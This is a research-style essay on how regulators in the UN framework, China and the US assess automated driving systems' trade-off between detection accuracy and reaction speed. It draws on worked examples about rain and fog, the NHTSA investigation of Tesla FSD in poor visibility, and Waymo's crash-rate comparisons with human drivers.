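The January 2026 draft, as quoted by Sidley, requires the ADS in normal driving to "detect and respond to objects and events" relevant to its task, and its driving "shall not cause a collision". If a collision is unavoidable, the ADS "shall aim to mitigate its severity". After a failure, it must reach a mitigated risk condition, usually a stop in a safe place. A British working paper from September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists faults, collisions and leaving the ODD among the reasons for such a stop, and treats the definition of the condition as an open question.

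The word "cause" is open to interpretation. Uber could have claimed that its car did not cause the Tempe crash, because Elaine Herzberg was crossing where there was no crosswalk. It would have had more trouble arguing that the car met the duty to detect and respond, since the car detected her well before the impact and kept going. But that duty has no time or distance limit, so an authority would still have to decide how late a response can be.

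Sidley found no quantitative performance requirements in the January draft. Most of the changes GlobalAutoRegs lists between April and June concern numbering and wording, and a few concern fallback and data recording. The adopted regulation therefore very probably sets no limit on latency or accuracy. The GTR's annexes contain a deceleration threshold of 4 m/s², but it concerns braking, not decision time.

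The closest thing to a timing rule is that an ADS performs the driving task in "real time". According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide, an interpretation of that phrase was added to the official guidance in November. The interpretation allows a system to combine sensor readings with other information, such as maps. As the guide describes it, the interpretation doesn't include a figure in milliseconds.

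An ADS must not disrupt traffic unreasonably, which limits how far it can slow down to gain time to react. Britain proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), under which ordinary manoeuvres such as joining a motorway or waiting to turn are acceptable even if other drivers have to adjust. It is harder to decide how far below the speed limit a cautious car may drive, for example in rain.

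### Adding rain to a robotaxi's domain

Suppose an authority has approved a robotaxi for dry city streets at up to 50 km/h, and the company wants to add rain of up to 10 mm an hour. The company can probably reuse most of its argument about its procedures and data recorder, but it needs new argument and evidence that the vehicle can detect its surroundings and stop in that rain.

In this invented example, the car brakes at 8 m/s² on a dry road and 5 m/s² on a wet one. Raindrops and spray produce false lidar echoes, so the engineers consider making the tracker wait two more frames in the rain, which adds 0.2 seconds.

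| Road and setting | Latency | Stopping distance from 50 km/h | Highest driving speed that allows a stop in 19 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.5 s | 19 m | 50 km/h |
| Wet, same setting | 0.5 s | 26 m | 41 km/h |
| Wet, two extra frames | 0.7 s | 29 m | 39 km/h |

If the company's car kept driving at 50 km/h with the extra frames, it would still be going about 36 km/h when it hit a pedestrian who stepped out 19 metres ahead. The car has to slow down in the rain even without the extra frames, and adding them means slowing by only about another 3 km/h. That seems worthwhile if they prevent many false alarms. A fixed latency limit of 0.5 seconds would forbid the extra frames, but the company can justify them in a safety case.

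The company would have to show how often the detector misses someone under an umbrella at 19 metres, and how often the car brakes for spray. It would need evidence that its simulator reproduces the effect of rain on each type of sensor. It would also have to show that the car detects when the rain exceeds 10 mm an hour and can then stop somewhere safe.

An average could hide how much worse a detector performs in rain. If the detector misses 0.1 percent of pedestrians in dry weather and 0.5 percent in rain, and a tenth of the encounters happen in rain, the overall miss rate is 0.14 percent. The company is asking for permission to drive in rain, where its car misses pedestrians five times as often, so an assessor should insist on separate figures for those conditions.

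Moving the same software to another vehicle raises a similar problem. Britain and its approval agency are considering whether a supplier could get an ADS approved separately from any vehicle and then sell it to several carmakers. This would avoid repeated assessments, though they suggest in their paper that the system be validated in each vehicle. That seems essential because a van with weaker brakes has less time to react than a car running the same software.

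### China's standard

GB 44721-2026 applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs. It covers cars, buses and lorries with Level 3 or Level 4 automation, but excludes automated parking. A Level 3 system drives by itself but needs a person ready to take over, while a Level 4 system doesn't need one within its ODD. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), China's delegate told a UN meeting in January that the standard builds on the draft GTR and adds more detailed provisions.

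Some of the requirements depend on the level of automation. A Level 3 system must monitor whether the driver is ready to take over. If the driver doesn't take over when needed, the system must be able to change lanes and stop at the roadside, clear of traffic. It may stop in its lane only if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. The driver can intervene throughout, and the system cannot be used again until somebody restarts the vehicle. A Level 4 system must stop in a safe area, either at the roadside or in its lane, depending on how serious the failure is.

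The automation level matters much less for the accuracy-speed trade-off. A driver who needs several seconds to take over can't help avoid a pedestrian 19 metres ahead, so a Level 3 car has no more time to react than a Level 4 car on the same street. Driving speed, visibility and grip matter far more, and the Chinese standard covers them mainly through its scenarios.

SESEC, a European standards office in China, describes three layers of checks in *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*. Reviewers examine the company's ability to manage safety and then audit its safety file. A third party tests the system in simulation, on a track and on the road, following separate Chinese standards for each. SESEC adds that the mandatory standard sets requirements for particular scenarios and that the tests reflect Chinese traffic.

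Neither SESEC nor Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) mentions a limit on latency or detection errors. The Chinese standard's general benchmark is a competent, attentive human driver, which is about as vague as the UN's competent and careful driver. UN Regulation 157, though, provides two mathematical models of a careful driver on a motorway. Any comparable Chinese numbers are more likely to be in the companion test standards.

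Standard tests make robotaxis easier to compare because each one faces the same pedestrian at the same distance. They also require the car to stop, however persuasive the company's safety file is. But makers can tune their systems to known scenarios, and test standards become outdated. The Chinese track standard dates from 2022, before companies began to replace separate driving modules with single neural networks on a large scale. The UN approach works better for an unusual ODD or a new design because the maker has to find the relevant tests itself, but it makes it harder to tell which of two approved cars is safer.

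China's combination of tests and a safety file looks stronger on paper, as long as passing the tests doesn't replace reading the file. A draft revision of the country's road traffic law would also make the declared conditions legally binding. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, makers would have to ensure that nobody could switch on the ADS outside those conditions.

### Who judges, and who draws the boundary

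Two honest authorities could disagree about the robotaxi company's argument about rain. One might accept a miss rate of 0.5 percent because human drivers also miss people in the rain. The other might refuse approval until the company found a better detector. Under the 1958 treaty, an approval from the more lenient authority also counts in the other countries, so a maker that expected a close decision would have reason to apply there.

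The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) raised a related objection to earlier EU rules for ADSs, arguing that an audit was not enough to show that a car would obey another country's traffic laws. It wanted tests on that country's roads. It also objected that the rules required cars to anticipate hazards but did not explicitly assess whether they did. Both objections have some merit when applied to Regulation 185, which relies even more openly on documents. The co-chair of the group that drafted it told the UN forum in March that the rules depend less on strict pass/fail tests than on the safety case, the management system and monitoring in use.

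According to a British working paper from 30 September 2026, some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching provision on how to assess them, so an authority could have to improvise. Some assessment provisions also have no matching requirement. The paper raises the options of aligning the assessment section with the rest, simplifying it or removing it. Another list of unresolved issues, on GlobalAutoRegs, includes how a maker should describe its ODD and in how much detail.

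The drafters' main response is a guidance document, which explains the requirements with examples but adds no obligations. Delegates expect to vote on it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), about two months after the regulation can take effect. Since October, authorities and industry have also held a regular workshop to compare interpretations. Draft amendments are due by January 2028 and January 2029. These steps should reduce disagreements about what the wording means, but they will do less to settle how many missed pedestrians are too many unless the guidance eventually includes worked numerical examples.

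Another criticism of the ODD is that makers can define it to suit themselves. A company whose detector performs badly in rain can exclude anything above 2 mm an hour and avoid the hard tests. This is reasonable in itself, and much better than driving in rain unprepared. The limit also burdens the company, because its cars have to stop somewhere safe whenever heavier rain starts, and a fleet that kept doing so might break the duty not to disrupt traffic. Makers also cannot exclude a child running into the road simply by declaring that it won't happen.

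A boundary that nobody outside the company can observe is harder to excuse. If the ODD excluded "degraded perception conditions", the company could claim after almost any crash that the car had been outside its ODD. Measurable limits prevent this only if the car records the measurements, because an investigator would need to compare the logged rainfall with the declared maximum. There may also be gaps between regulators. *Type Approval for ADS* (2026) points out that the rules on these vehicles extend well beyond type approval. For example, the body that permits a robotaxi service in a city might describe rain differently from the body that approved the car.

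### One model for the whole task

End-to-end systems make some of this evidence harder to produce. In a system with separate modules, the robotaxi company could show an assessor that the tracker waits for three frames in dry weather and five in rain. An end-to-end network may have no such setting. It can take the same time to process every image and still brake later in rain, because it learned from its training data to wait for enough visual evidence before responding. The company could measure that delay only by observing how the system behaves in each scenario.

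Japan raised end-to-end systems with the UN working group in October 2026. In its paper, Japan wrote that these systems respond flexibly to traffic and have less need for detailed maps. It also listed three concerns: outsiders can see little of how the system decides, its behaviour is hard to reproduce, and investigators may struggle to find the root cause of a crash. By late autumn, Japan had collected the views of governments and industry. They broadly agreed that Regulation 185 already fits such systems and that regulators shouldn't treat them as a special case, though explanations of the system's behaviour were important. Japan now proposes to discuss whether the regulation or its guidance needs changes.

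The majority view is sensible for tests, since a dummy in the road can test any design equally well, but it is less convincing for investigations. In Tempe, the NTSB could identify the one-second wait because Uber had written it as a separate function. With an end-to-end system, investigators could change one thing in the recorded images, such as the lighting or the bicycle, and replay them to see whether the car braked earlier. That would show what the system was sensitive to, but not whether anybody had chosen the delay.

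Retraining a single network on rainy images can also change how it drives everywhere, whereas a modular system might need only a new detector for rain. Suppose the network failed 5 of 10,000 dry scenarios both before and after retraining. The five failures afterwards could be in different scenarios, including one with a child that the old version handled well. An assessor would have to compare the versions scenario by scenario to find out.

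The Netherlands has proposed regulating AI in vehicles mainly through the maker's procedures for data, training, testing and updates, without special tests for each product or a new approval for each updated model. Makers would welcome this, and frequent updates can improve safety. But the proposal would handle the accuracy-speed trade-off safely only if the procedures included the scenario-by-scenario comparison, with response times, because one update could change the results in every scenario.

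China's approach is more specific. On 10 November it published six drafts on AI in vehicles for comment, including one on developing end-to-end models and another on testing systems that use them. They would be guidance, so a manufacturer could ignore them without violating GB 44721-2026.

### How much of the ODD the tests cover

A safety case for a whole operational design domain (ODD) is limited by how much of the ODD it covers, but there are several ways to calculate coverage. In a hypothetical example, a company has tested its robotaxi in three of four conditions.

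| Condition | Share of driving | Share of serious hazards | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, day | 60% | 30% | Yes |
| Dry, night | 25% | 25% | Yes |
| Rain, day | 10% | 15% | Yes |
| Rain, night | 5% | 30% | No |

The tests cover 75 percent of the conditions, 95 percent of the driving and 70 percent of the serious hazards. The company would naturally quote the 95 percent figure. It could also raise the 75 percent figure without running another test. If it split dry days into morning, midday and afternoon, it would have tested five of six conditions, or 83 percent. A critic could lower the figure to 50 percent by splitting only rainy nights, into light, moderate and heavy rain.

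Weighting by hazard makes the most sense for safety, but nobody knows the hazard shares in advance. Crash records of human drivers in the same city would give a first estimate. They could overstate the hazard of darkness, which affects people more than lidar, and understate the hazard of spray from a lorry, which may affect lidar more.

Researchers could start by agreeing on one grid of conditions for all makers, with fixed boundaries for rain, light, driving speed and road type. They could then use the reports that makers must file on cars in use to check whether cars have more serious events per kilometre in untested cells of the grid than in tested cells of similar difficulty. If so, coverage would be worth putting in a rule. Otherwise, the grid would probably be leaving out whatever makes a scene hard, such as parked vans that hide pedestrians. A new UN task force on sharing information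 about scenarios, due to meet for the first time on 17 December 2026, would be an obvious place to agree on the grid.

### Making safety cases comparable

Even with a common grid, two companies will rarely declare the same ODD. In an Arizona State University thesis, O'Malley proposes a standard set of scenarios for comparing vehicles with identical ODDs and abilities, plus a partly random set so that makers can't prepare for everything. This would be more useful if regulators applied it to the overlap between ODDs. For example, two robotaxis might have different rain limits but both drive on 50 km/h streets in up to 5 mm of rain an hour. Each company could run the same scenarios for those shared conditions and report its misses, false alarms and response times. Regulators would then see how each had balanced accuracy against decision speed, without prescribing the balance.

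The European Commission is looking at safety indicators from cars in use. It tested some on American recordings of human drivers that include 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near crashes. The best indicator, based on the distance to the vehicle ahead, rated a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88.3 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. If the ratings follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught 80 percent of the crashes would also flag about 20 percent of normal driving. Such an indicator could reveal a trend across a large fleet, but it is too crude to decide between two conflicting safety cases, and following distance doesn't measure the risk of hitting a pedestrian who steps out from the kerb.

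The assessors need testing as well. A researcher could give the same safety cases to two authorities and count how often they reach the same decision, but raw agreement can be misleading. If each authority approves 90 percent of cases, they will agree 82 percent of the time even if they decide at random. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

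If the authorities agreed on 85 percent of cases, κ would be (0.85 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement. Such a low κ would be alarming for a system where countries accept one another's approvals.

Two authorities can agree because both overlooked the same mistake, so the researcher could also plant flaws in the files, such as braking distances for rain that were measured on a dry track, or a response time measured with a more sensitive detector setting than the car uses. If one authority found 70 percent of the planted flaws and another found 40 percent, testing each on about 42 flaws would usually be enough to detect the difference. Companies would be reluctant to lend real safety cases because they contain trade secrets, but safety cases for retired versions of the software might be suitable.

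## The US investigation of Tesla in poor visibility

A robotaxi approved for rain of up to 10 mm an hour has to detect when the rain gets heavier. Since October 2024, NHTSA has been investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software can similarly detect when sun glare, fog or airborne dust prevents its cameras from capturing a clear view of the road. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes, but it is not an ADS because a driver has to supervise it throughout. The investigation is still relevant to any rule that varies with the environment, because such a rule works only if the car can detect which environment it is in.

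### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA opened the investigation after four crashes, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). A Tesla killed a pedestrian in one crash, and another crash caused a reported injury. The agency wanted to know whether FSD could detect poor visibility and respond to it, whether similar crashes had happened, and what Tesla's updates had changed. The investigation covered about 2.4 million cars.

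NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), a letter sent the next month, counted visibility as reduced only if the car could not fix the problem itself. That excluded ordinary rain and darkness, which wipers and headlights may deal with. NHTSA also suspected that drivers didn't realise they were responsible for choosing the ODD. With an ADS, by contrast, the manufacturer declares the ODD and the system has to stay inside it.

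In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which Electrek (2026) describes as the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, with one death and one injury, and lists six more incidents to examine. In the crashes investigators reviewed, the system failed to detect what was impairing its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

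An alert that comes only when an obstacle is visible is nearly useless in fog. Suppose a car at 30 m/s (108 km/h) approaches a stationary vehicle. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 m/s² needs 45 + 90 = 135 metres to stop. If visibility is 80 metres, an alert when the vehicle comes into view is too late for the driver to stop before hitting it. The system therefore has to warn the driver about the fog before an obstacle comes into view.

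Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars don't show that FSD is worse than people, who also crash in fog and glare. NHTSA has asked for the miles driven with FSD, but not for the miles driven in poor visibility, so it couldn't use the answer to calculate a crash rate for those conditions. The count may also be too low, since Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly.

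### Tesla's account

Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021 and developed software to detect when the cameras' view was poor. On 28 June 2024, the day after it told NHTSA about a fatal crash in November 2023, it began developing an update to that software. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, though not necessarily prevented them. It apparently would not have changed the other six.

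Tesla's fuller explanation is not public. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of the company's answers secret permanently, on the grounds that competitors could use them to improve their own technology. NHTSA cites an April 2025 earnings call, however, in which Tesla told investors about "direct photon-counting", a technique that it said eliminated the effect of glare on its cameras. The name suggests that the software works from raw sensor readings rather than processed pictures. This could recover detail from a bright image, but it would help much less in thick fog, where little of the light from a distant car reaches the camera.

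Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued on X in 2025 that radar and lidar make a car less safe when they contradict its cameras. Cooper and Levy described this problem of conflicting sensors. Removing the radar saves the time needed to resolve such conflicts, but it also removes a separate source of data that could reveal when the cameras are seeing badly. NHTSA has demanded everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", though the title is little evidence without the document's contents.

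NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in a letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency also listed 15 public statements, including Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and asked Tesla whether each is accurate. Tesla states in a footnote on its website that FSD requires active supervision, but a driver who believed Musk would have less reason to watch for fog.

### Misses, false alarms and four delays

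In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA comes close to asking Tesla how it set the trade-off between accuracy and speed. It asks how long the system takes, for each kind of poor visibility, to recognise the condition, decide whether to keep driving, alert the driver and switch itself off. If recognition took two seconds, the alert half a second and the driver's reaction 1.5 seconds, a car at 30 m/s would travel 120 metres into fog before the driver braked.

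The agency also asks how often Tesla's visibility detector is right and wrong, and what threshold it uses. For each update since April 2023 that reduced needless braking or slowing in poor visibility, it asks whether misses changed as a result. Tesla has been under pressure to reduce both misses and needless braking. In a May 2022 letter about an earlier investigation, NHTSA (2022) counted 758 reports of unexpected braking in Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years.

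Alerts raise the same conflict. In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA wants to know why. If the alert often appeared in harmless conditions, a quieter one would annoy drivers less, but a driver looking away from the screen could easily miss it.

NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended Tesla's deadline to reply from 12 August to 23 September for eight of the answers, including the one on needless braking. As of early December 2026, the agency does not appear to have closed the case or sought a recall.

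### Driverless Teslas

The engineering analysis covers only FSD Beta and FSD (Supervised), both of which require a supervising driver. It doesn't cover Tesla's driverless taxis, which NHTSA asked about during the earlier stage. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-02* (2025) asked which parts of the ODD the car would monitor itself, which parts Tesla's staff would monitor, and what the car would do when it left the ODD.

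NHTSA also asked whether Tesla would treat fog at the start of a ride differently from fog that appeared during it. Tesla can refuse a trip before it starts, but a car halfway along a motorway has passengers aboard and traffic behind it, and may have nowhere safe to stop. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) states that Tesla's entire reply to a follow-up question about the taxis is confidential.

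NHTSA has opened separate files on the driverless cars, but for other reasons. One concerns the certification of the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals and entered commercial service in Austin in September 2026, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Another, NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), follows a petition concerning about 1,000 Robotaxis. Tesla has said that it is building its driverless system on FSD (Supervised), so a weakness in recognising fog could also affect the driverless cars, which have no driver to take over.

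### How a car can judge its own visibility

The simplest method is to measure image quality. Fog lowers contrast and softens edges, while glare turns parts of the picture white. But a snowy field also has little contrast in clear air, and glare can hide a stopped car while the rest of the picture looks fine.

The recognition network's confidence is also unreliable. Cheng and colleagues trained networks to read handwritten digits and then showed them 10,000 pictures of clothing. For about 4,000 of the pictures, a network was at least 95 percent confident that it was looking at a digit. Making the scores less extreme and rejecting the low ones filtered out many of these mistakes. Another kind of monitor records which of a network's units switch on during training and raises an alarm when it later detects an unfamiliar pattern. Its designer chooses how many units may differ from a recorded pattern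 before the alarm is raised. Allowing more differences reduces false alarms but makes misses more likely.

A car can also detect poor visibility by comparing its sensors. Radar penetrates fog much better than a camera does, so if only the radar detects a vehicle, that suggests the camera's view is poor. But radar also detects harmless objects such as steel plates, and visibility can be poor even when sensors agree, since fog can blind a camera and a lidar at once. A car with only cameras can compare overlapping views, but fog affects all of them.

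Another method uses familiar objects, such as road signs. In even fog by day, an object's contrast C falls with its distance x:

C = C₀·e^(−kx)

where C₀ is its contrast close up and k describes how thick the fog is. Suppose a sign has a contrast of 0.3 from 60 metres away and 0.6 from 20 metres. Then k = ln(0.6/0.3)/40, or about 0.017 per metre. Visibility, taken as the distance at which an object keeps five percent of its contrast, is about 3/k, or 173 metres. If the measured ratio of the two contrasts is wrong by ten percent, the answer could be anywhere from 152 to 204 metres.

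A sign can also be visible at a distance where a person is not. In the same fog, a camera that needs a contrast of 0.1 could pick out a bold sign (C₀ = 0.9) at 127 metres, but someone in dull clothes (C₀ = 0.3) at only 63 metres. The method also works only where there is a sign, and it measures only the fog between the car and that sign, so it would miss a thicker bank beyond it.

### At the edge of the fog

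Even a fairly good estimate of visibility causes problems near a threshold. Suppose a rule requires a car to switch to a slower "fog mode" whenever visibility is below 100 metres. The fog thickens slowly, and the car's estimates are within about ten percent of the true visibility. In the last column, the car enters fog mode below 100 metres but leaves it only above 120 metres.

| Time | True visibility | Estimate | One threshold | Two thresholds |
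|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 110 m | 112 m | Normal | Normal |
| 5 s | 107 m | 98 m | Fog | Fog |
| 10 s | 104 m | 109 m | Normal | Fog |
| 15 s | 101 m | 96 m | Fog | Fog |
| 20 s | 98 m | 103 m | Normal | Fog |
| 25 s | 95 m | 91 m | Fog | Fog |

Using two thresholds instead of one cuts the car's mode changes from five to one in 25 seconds, so it doesn't repeatedly slow down and speed up in front of other traffic. The gap between the thresholds has to be wider than the usual error, or the car will keep switching. An inspector also has to know the car's recent history, because either mode may be correct at 110 metres.

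Averaging the estimates would also steady them, but the car would react late. If visibility drops from 300 metres to 60 at the edge of a fog bank, the average of the last ten readings, taken once a second, needs nine seconds to fall below 100 metres. By then, a car travelling at 30 m/s would be 270 metres into the bank. It is better to slow gently after one bad reading and speed up only after several good ones, though a car that slowed too readily would hold up traffic on clear days.

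The rule could also drop the fog mode and lower the driving speed continuously, as UN Regulation 157 requires when detection range falls. With a delay of half a second and braking at 5 m/s², the stopping-distance formula gives a maximum speed of 111 km/h at 110 metres of visibility, 105 at 100 metres and 99 at 90. A ten-metre error in measuring visibility therefore changes the driving speed by about 6 km/h. This looks like the best remedy for gradual changes, but leaving the ODD is a yes-or-no decision, so that boundary still needs two thresholds.

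Continuous adjustment does not solve the problem of a sudden fog bank either. At 60 metres of visibility, the car should be travelling at 80 km/h. Slowing to that speed from 108 km/h at a gentle 2 m/s² takes four seconds and about 100 metres, during which the car cannot stop within the visible distance. To slow down earlier, it would need a warning from outside, perhaps from a car ahead. Glare can appear just as suddenly when a car turns a corner, but it is more predictable because the car can calculate the sun's position relative to its own direction from the time and its location. It cannot calculate whether a cloud or a building will block the sun.

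### The trade-off in choosing the rule

Recognising the environment also takes time, so the judgement that selects the rule has its own accuracy-speed trade-off. Cheng and colleagues describe a monitor that objects when a value inside the network lies more than three standard deviations from its average. If the values follow a bell curve, it will object to about 0.3 percent of perfectly normal frames. Suppose the car processes ten frames a second, and the monitor also recognises fog in 70 percent of foggy frames. Requiring several objections in a row would have these effects, if errors in different frames were independent:

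| Objections in a row | False alarms on a clear road | Average time to recognise fog |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 an hour | 0.14 s |
| 2 | One every 3 hours | 0.35 s |
| 3 | One every 1,000 hours | 0.64 s |

Waiting three frames adds little delay, but real errors can last longer. If sunlight reflected off a wet road caused an error lasting two seconds, the monitor would have to wait more than 20 frames to filter it out, and a car travelling at 30 m/s would cover over 60 metres in that time. How long such errors last on real roads therefore matters more than the error rate for a single frame.

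Researchers could drive a car into fog of different thicknesses on a test track, using fog machines and an independent visibility meter, and record how far it travelled before it recognised the fog each time. They could then drive the same car in clear air on wet roads, towards low sun and past pale walls, and count how often it slowed for no reason and how long each mistake lasted. The software settings would have to be the same in both tests.

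A regulator could also specify which rule applies when the car's system is uncertain whether it is in fog. If the stricter rule applied, a delay in recognising that the car had left the fog would only lengthen the trip. When the car enters fog, however, the system may not detect any uncertainty at first, and that delay would still be dangerous.

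## Waymo's crash record, place by place

A regulator could judge makers by how often their cars crash in each environment instead of setting a rule for the accuracy-speed trade-off. This would avoid the problem of recognising fog. Waymo's record is the best available test of this idea because the company publishes its mileage as well as its crashes.

### The published comparison

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same five cities, leaving out freeways and counting crashes regardless of fault. Its cars were in 82 percent fewer crashes that injured anyone, 82 percent fewer that set off an airbag, and 95 percent fewer that caused serious injury or death.

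The table shows injury crashes per million miles. The last column is an approximate 95% confidence interval calculated from the other figures. It allows for chance in Waymo's crash count but treats the human rate as exact.

| City | Waymo's miles | Waymo's rate | Human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 62–78% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 87–93% |
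| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 55–74% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 71–92% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | 74–95% |

Waymo's crash rate varies much less between cities than the human rate does. Waymo's largest reduction relative to human drivers is in San Francisco, mainly because human drivers crash so often there. Waymo's cars had more injury crashes per mile in San Francisco than in Phoenix or Austin.

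Serious crashes are much rarer. The published rates imply that Waymo had three, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. With so few Waymo crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from 85 to 99 percent. Waymo reports a 100 percent reduction in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two serious crashes there. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had none about 15 percent of the time by chance.

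The types of crash reveal slightly more about the trade-off. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against 404 expected for human drivers, and 7 with pedestrians, against 93. But it had 88 rear-end injury crashes, nearly half of its total, against 169 expected. Needless braking could account for some of these, but so could correct stops in front of inattentive drivers. Waymo's summary doesn't separate the crashes in which its car was hit from behind, and doing so still wouldn't show why the car had braked.

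### What other researchers found

Waymo's employees produced the comparison. They published the method in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues). Anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) did its own study of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers had, almost the same as Waymo's figure. For all crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police, the reduction was 68 percent. It was 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and only 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4 percent higher than for human drivers.

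San Francisco therefore has Waymo's best result on one measure and a fairly modest one on the other. The results don't contradict each other, because the studies cover different periods and IIHS included crashes without injuries. A regulator would have to choose the measure before looking at the results, or each side could quote the measure it preferred.

IIHS's more basic complaint was that companies must report crashes to NHTSA but not the miles they drive. Only Waymo volunteers its mileage. IIHS judged 50 crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving Zoox vehicles serious enough to report to the police, but it could not calculate a crash rate for either company. It also had to remove hundreds of duplicate records and discard about a quarter of the reported crashes. A regulator would have to require makers to report mileage, preferably by environment, before it could judge them by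 results.

Two other kinds of study support Waymo's figures. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which found 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for injuries. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent. The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on that study, so it is not fully independent. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for all companies, which doesn't require the missing mileage data. This method can't measure how often the cars crash, but the mix is consistent with Waymo's large reductions at intersections and in single-vehicle crashes.

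### A human benchmark that varies

The benchmark, meaning the human crash rate used for comparison, also has to vary with the environment. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues report in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* that human drivers have about 2.4 injury crashes per million freeway miles in Atlanta and 0.7 in Phoenix. The same fleet's crash rate could be well below the Atlanta benchmark and well above the Phoenix one.

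Rates also differ within a city. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, divided three counties into cells of about 1.3 square kilometres and calculated the human crash rate in each. They then weighted the cells by where Waymo's cars had driven:

benchmark = Σ(m × λ) / Σm

where m is the fleet's mileage in a cell, λ is the human crash rate there, and Σ means adding up over all the cells. The result is the rate that human drivers would have if they drove in the same places as the fleet.

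An invented city with two districts shows why this matters.

| District | Human crashes per million miles | Share of human driving | Share of fleet's driving | Fleet's crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suburbs | 2 | 80% | 40% | 3.75 |
| Centre | 8 | 20% | 60% | 2.5 |

The average human crash rate is 3.2 and the fleet's is 3.0, so the fleet looks only 6 percent better. Weighting the human average by where the fleet drove raises it to 5.6, which makes the fleet look 46 percent better. This comparison is fairer, but the average still hides the fleet's record in the suburbs, where it crashes nearly twice as often as human drivers do.

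For Waymo, the adjustment raised the benchmark by 10 to 47 percent in San Francisco, depending on the severity of the crash, and by 12 to 20 percent in the county around Phoenix. In Los Angeles, the effect ranged from a 7 percent decrease to a 34 percent increase. Waymo now uses this method in its published comparison.

Crash rates also vary with the time of day. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues used traffic data to estimate when people drive. Between midnight and 4 a.m., human crash rates were roughly two to five times the average on weekdays and up to six times at weekends. Waymo's cars drove a disproportionate share of their miles late at night and in dense districts. Adjusting for time and location made the human benchmark 1.41 to 1.71 times as high. Waymo had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than that benchmark over 127 million miles (95% interval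 77 to 88 percent) and 90 percent fewer serious ones (78 to 100 percent).

Without the adjustment, the reduction calculated from the same injury crashes would have been roughly 69 to 75 percent. The adjustment makes Waymo look somewhat better, but Waymo has an advantage even without it.

The higher night-time benchmark is debatable, since people crash more at night partly because more of them are drunk or tired. Those drivers belong in the comparison if the aim is to measure what Waymo's cars change on today's roads, but not if it is to test a car against the careful and competent driver of the UN rules. Waymo points out that nobody knows how many miles drunk people drive, which makes a benchmark for sober drivers hard to calculate.

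The comparison also cannot be adjusted for weather because mileage data are missing. There is no published benchmark for driving in fog or heavy rain in these cities, so the comparison is least informative about the conditions where the trade-off is hardest to set.

### How many miles each environment needs

If a fleet's true death rate is r per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without a death is e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3. So after n miles with no deaths, the 95% upper limit on the death rate is about 3/n.

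*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American traffic death rate at 1.34 per 100 million miles in 2022, and at roughly 1.1 to 1.4 since 2014. If the human death rate is 1.26, near the middle of that range, a fleet would have to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers. It would need about 375 million miles if there were one death, and 500 million if there were two.

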